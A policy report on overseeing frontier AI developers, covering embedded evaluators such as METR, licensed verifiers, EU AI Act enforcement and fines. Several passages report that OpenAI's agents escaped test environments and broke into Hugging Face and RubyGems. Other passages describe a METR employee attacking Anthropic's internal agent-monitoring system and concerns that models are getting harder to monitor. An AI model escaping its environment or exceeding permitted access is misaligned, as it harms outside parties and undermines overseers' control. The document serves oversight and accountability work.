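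For a first attempt during a live incident, this was valuable work, and OpenAI gave the team more data than it had to. But a company should not decide which parts of its own accident outsiders may examine. When an airliner crashes, a public body investigates without needing the airline's permission and can examine its management as well as the aircraft. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of an AI incident should look for root causes in training and assess whether the planned fixes would address them, and that this could take weeks or months.

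### From short visits to embedded assessments

METR had already tried a more preventive approach. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of agents operating inside the companies without permission. In March, one METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about and that testing a finished model through an outside connection could not have revealed.

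In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed turning such visits into a lasting arrangement. In an embedded assessment, outsiders usually work in the company's offices with access like that of employees who assess the same risks. They would start with three areas:

- whether monitors cover what the company's agents do, and whether people act on the alerts;
- what the agents have permission to do, and whether they can get around the limits;
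- whether models behave as intended throughout training as well as on the day of release.

The assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to give a specific reason. It could redact sensitive facts but not unwelcome findings, and the assessors would reveal whether a redaction mattered. Serious unresolved problems would go first to the board and eventually to a government body.

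Companies risk more leaks when assessors work in their offices, because assessors overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Companies may also fear that assessors will find something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest staff vetting, separate work areas and a waiting period before assessors can join a competitor. These measures are familiar from banking and nuclear power, where inspectors have worked on site for decades. Some leaks will probably happen anyway, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that leaving internal systems unexamined is also risky.

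Company heads have been surprisingly open to outside evaluation. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing employee-like access, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman then committed to similar access, and xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Accenture is also the largest customer for its programming tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

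On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require some redactions. It is too early to judge the results, because the published reviews from October and November relied on documents, data and interviews.

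Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the arrangement can't work because METR has too few people and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges is right about authority, but the work can still be useful. METR found real vulnerabilities during its three-week visit without any legal power. Goodwill is enough for finding faults that a company wants to fix. It will probably fail when a finding would delay an important launch, which is when the public would most need the assessor to stay.

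### Licensed verifiers and the risk of leniency

Some American legislators want the government to license private verifiers and let developers choose among them. Proposals of this kind include a draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act and Virginia's SB 384, and New York's S. 10373 is similar. Virginia has also ordered a study of the idea.

Licensing verifiers would mean the state didn't have to hire hundreds of specialists whose salaries it can't match, and it could withdraw the licence of a verifier that did poor work. Several competing verifiers might also improve their methods faster than a single agency would.

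Verifiers might compete on leniency instead. There are few large developers, so a verifier might have only five clients and could lose a fifth of its income if it failed one and that client left. A licence does not remove that pressure, as Gujarat's certified pollution auditors showed. The main American credit rating agencies had official recognition before 2008, but banks chose and paid the agency that rated their mortgage securities, and could go to another if they expected a poor rating. The pressure to be lenient would be stronger if a certificate also protected a developer from lawsuits, as it would under some versions of the proposal.

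Supporters can answer that a verifier with a reputation for easy passes would be worthless to insurers and large customers. That may restrain verifiers when those buyers can tell a careful audit from a careless one, but few can at present. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. It would accredit auditors and could remove them, while the government would have final approval of its standards. They also want standard contracts, so a developer can't shop around for softer terms.

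The state could also make it harder for AI developers to quietly drop a strict verifier. Companies listed in the United States already have to disclose when they change their financial auditor and whether they had disagreed with the previous one. The state could require an AI developer that replaces its verifier to file the same kind of notice, and the outgoing verifier could add its own account.

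## Checking compliance: the regulator's tests and penalties

A company can usually ignore the findings that auditors and embedded assessors publish, but a public authority can force it to respond. In the EU that authority is the European Commission, which has had its full powers over model providers since 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure and took effect on 10 August 2026.

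### From a suspicion to a fine

An EU case would normally go through these steps, although the Commission can skip some of them:

1. Somebody raises a concern. A downstream provider can complain about the company whose model it uses. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can send a "qualified alert" about a risk. The Commission can also act on its own initiative.
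2. The Commission asks the provider for documents or information.
3. If the answers don't settle whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office evaluates the model.
4. The Commission can require the provider to comply, add mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept commitments from the provider and make them binding.
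5. It opens formal proceedings, which can lead to a fine.
6. It sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
7. It fines the provider or closes the case.

The Commission can investigate before step 5. It can ask questions, test the model and demand changes without opening proceedings.

The Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It can do this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the evidence shows an apparent breach of the Act. If a new model were giving users working instructions for making a pathogen, the Commission could order such measures before finishing its investigation.

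After the preliminary findings, the provider can see the Commission's file, which may contain a competitor's secrets. The provider itself gets redacted copies of the documents that the findings mention. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read everything in the file except the authorities' internal papers, but they can't share what they read with the provider. If one of them takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the Commission has to be told.

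The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission may need much of that time. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened its first case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed a fine of €120 million two years later. At that speed, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, when the model would probably be long out of date.

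Both outside sources of suspicion have weaknesses. A small firm that builds its product on a provider's model may be afraid to complain about that provider. The scientific panel has less reason to be afraid, since *Article 68* of the Act requires its members to be independent of all AI providers. But the panel is new. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and it doesn't appear to have published an alert yet.

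### What the Commission can see

The AI Act mentions access to a model through an API (the connection that other software uses to send it requests) and through other suitable means, "including source code". Regulation 2026/1755 is much more specific. Under it, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can reach. It can also set a minimum speed, so a provider can't technically comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. This is much more access than outside testers usually get by agreement.

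It would still be a mistake in most cases for the Commission to ask for the weights. Another copy would increase the risk of theft, and the Commission can learn nearly as much by working on the provider's servers. The power to request them is most useful as a threat against a provider that claims its servers can't support a proper test.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, as far as this is necessary to protect the test, so that the provider doesn't see the test questions. But people also use logs to find out that a test has gone wrong, as the AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 did. If the Commission has logging switched off, its own testers should keep a full record and somebody has to watch the model while it works, though the regulation requires neither.

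### Who tests for the Commission

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can publish a call for applicants and keep a standing list of those who qualify, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work under the EU's procurement rules.

Appointed experts must be independent of every AI provider. The Commission judges this by looking at shared ownership, management, staff or resources, at earlier appointments by the Commission, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests and show that they can protect confidential information.

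Suppose a biologist finished a paid test for OpenAI in September 2026, and the Commission wants her to test an Anthropic model in December. The Commission must take the contract into account, even though it was with a competitor, but it could still appoint her.

That discretion is probably necessary for now. The people who know most about testing frontier models learned by working for or with the companies that make them. A strict ban would exclude METR, for example, because of its ties to several providers. The danger is that the Commission gets used to making exceptions.

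A provider can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may then end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. The high bar is justified because a provider could otherwise delay a test by objecting to one expert after another.

### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft's broad access powers and made seven groups of requests in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The table compares the main requests with the final text.

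| Request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Public declarations of interest going back three years and covering close family | Experts must declare their interests, but the regulation itself doesn't require publication |
| From August 2028, automatic exclusion for a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months | The Commission takes such ties into account |
| A 12-month wait before an expert can join a provider | Nothing |
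| Compulsory removal of an expert whose independence is compromised | The Commission may end the appointment |
| Interim measures at any stage, and explicitly for models already on sale | Only before proceedings open, with no explicit mention of models already on sale |
| Protection for the identity of complainants | No specific rule |
| Grounds and amounts for periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies | The regulation mentions these penalties but gives neither |
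| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Nothing |
| Enough time for a complex evaluation | No minimum |
| Access to the model both with and without its safeguards | Not mentioned, though the general wording probably covers it |

The declaration of interests is the clearest gain because, according to Uuk, the draft did not require one. But the institute was more lenient than the Commission about past jobs. Until August 2028, it would have let people come straight from an AI company, with no restriction based on past ties, because so few others are qualified.

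The rule on versions without safeguards matters less because a provider must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation anyway. A model that refuses to answer biology questions would materially impede a biology test. Also, employees can usually use a version without refusals.

The lack of protection for complainants is a more serious omission, because a firm that depends on one model could lose access to it, or pay more for it, after complaining. The Commission can keep a complainant's name confidential under its general rules, but a firm deciding whether to complain would want a promise that it will. The lack of published summaries also matters. If the Commission tests a model, finds nothing wrong and publishes nothing, customers and researchers learn nothing from the test, even though it may have involved better access to the model than any other.

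### The first enforcement test

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models. She asked how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

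On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had been questioned about their agents' break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

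Both companies have replied. Their replies don't appear to be public, and in early December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was "currently assessing" them. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The case is therefore still at the second of the seven steps, and the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

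A third incident may be simpler to judge. In May 2026, OpenAI's models also left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software components. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required. It is easy to establish whether a report exists, but whether the Act required one depends on the same question as the rest of the case.

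### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for such work before release. Euronews reported that the break-ins happened during tests, before the models were on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

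There is also a practical argument for the exemption. Companies have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it. If every failed experiment could lead to a fine, they might run fewer experiments or disclose less.

The Commission has given two different answers about how the Act applies during testing. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. But an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," and said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

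The official's moderate-sounding version is hard to defend in law. The company made its mistake before anything escaped, when it tested the agents in an environment they could leave. If the Act didn't apply at that point, it is unclear which duty the company broke. Enforcement would also depend on luck, since the same careless test would be legal if the agents happened to attack a company with no European customers.

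The lifecycle answer avoids this problem and has some support in the Act, because Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from developing a model. But it leaves the largest models with little of the exemption, and a court may doubt that legislators meant that. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. He saw no consensus on models still in testing.

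*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. This exception probably doesn't help the Commission much, because OpenAI never meant its agents to reach Hugging Face, which makes the incident different from a planned trial outside the laboratory.

Timing could be another obstacle. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when the duties already applied, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission could more easily punish a failure that continued after 2 August, such as leaving a known weakness in a test environment or not filing a report that was due.

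The Commission's safest case would therefore probably be limited to whether the companies have had adequate safeguards since August for the models they already sell, and whether they answered its questions truthfully. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, which both have signed. Those commitments cover development, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act, so breaking a commitment about internal testing would be good evidence of carelessness but not necessarily an offence.

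If the EU wants to regulate internal testing, amending the Act would be better than waiting for a ruling from the EU's courts, which could take years and might settle only one case. An amendment could keep the exemption for ordinary research but withdraw it for agents that can reach the internet and were trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

### What a violation costs

The maximum EU fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The 3% figure is higher for providers with turnover above €500 million. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is the same for breaking its duties as for giving misleading information, ignoring a required measure or refusing access to its model.

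Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has the same limits, and California allows up to $1 million per violation.

The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, or about 11 days of turnover. The company takes in $1 million in less than an hour (treating a dollar as a euro). Illinois would have to prove 101 violations to reach that maximum, and it isn't clear how a court would count them, for example whether a developer that skipped a promised test on ten models committed one violation or ten.

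Suppose the company would lose €50 million by delaying a launch to finish its safety tests. In Europe, if it expected the maximum fine of €300 million, a 17% chance of being caught would make skipping the tests cost more on average than the delay. In Illinois, skipping them would save money even if the state were certain to find out. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum, so even the European penalty may not deter a company competing closely with its rivals.

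Withdrawal from the market is a stronger threat than a fine. If the EU accounted for a fifth of the company's sales, each month off the market would cost it about €167 million, and two months would cost more than the largest possible fine. Withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that use the model, which will make the Commission reluctant to order it. Periodic penalties would give the Commission an option between a single fine and a ban, so their missing details matter.

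Small American fines are less of a problem for the reporting and publication duties, since few companies would risk a public lawsuit to avoid publishing a document. But such fines are a weak deterrent when a decision is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Whether regulators have the people

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on other things, such as research and innovation policy. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit alone. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a current headcount for that unit.

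The size of the regulator's staff limits how many models it can evaluate. If a thorough evaluation takes six people three months, it uses 1.5 person-years. A unit of 100, with half its people testing models, could do about 33 evaluations a year, close to the 30 new models a year in the earlier example of 15 providers. A unit of 20 with the same share of testers could do six or seven, so it would have to choose models carefully, and most providers could expect nobody to check their results.

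Contractors can fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on the Code's four compulsory risks. At a hypothetical price of €300,000 to test one model for one risk, that would pay for 30 tests, enough to cover all four risks for seven models. The contractors would also come from the same small pool of testers that the companies use.

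Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and expertise. An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarised, asked more specifically that the EU be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, since the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. This seems the right priority. The office could repeat one important test from each Model Report, which would take far fewer people than a full evaluation, and providers wouldn't know in advance which test it would choose.

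Attorneys general in the American states can instead check whether a developer's public statements were misleading, by comparing its published framework with internal records they demand in an investigation. Lawyers can do most of this without testing a model. Employees who report problems are likely to be an important source of information, and California's law protects them from retaliation. From 2028, Illinois will also have the yearly audits to draw on.

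None of the three laws appears to give an attorney general a right to test models comparable to the Commission's. If a developer honestly reported that its tests had found no danger, but the tests were poor, a state would struggle to prove they were inadequate without hiring its own experts and persuading the developer or a court to give them access.

After the break-ins, some of the American response came through older laws instead. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and that a legal non-profit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the lawsuit completely without merit. A computer crime case doesn't depend on whether a model was on the market, so it avoids the argument over the research exemption, but it can begin only after somebody has broken into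 a computer.
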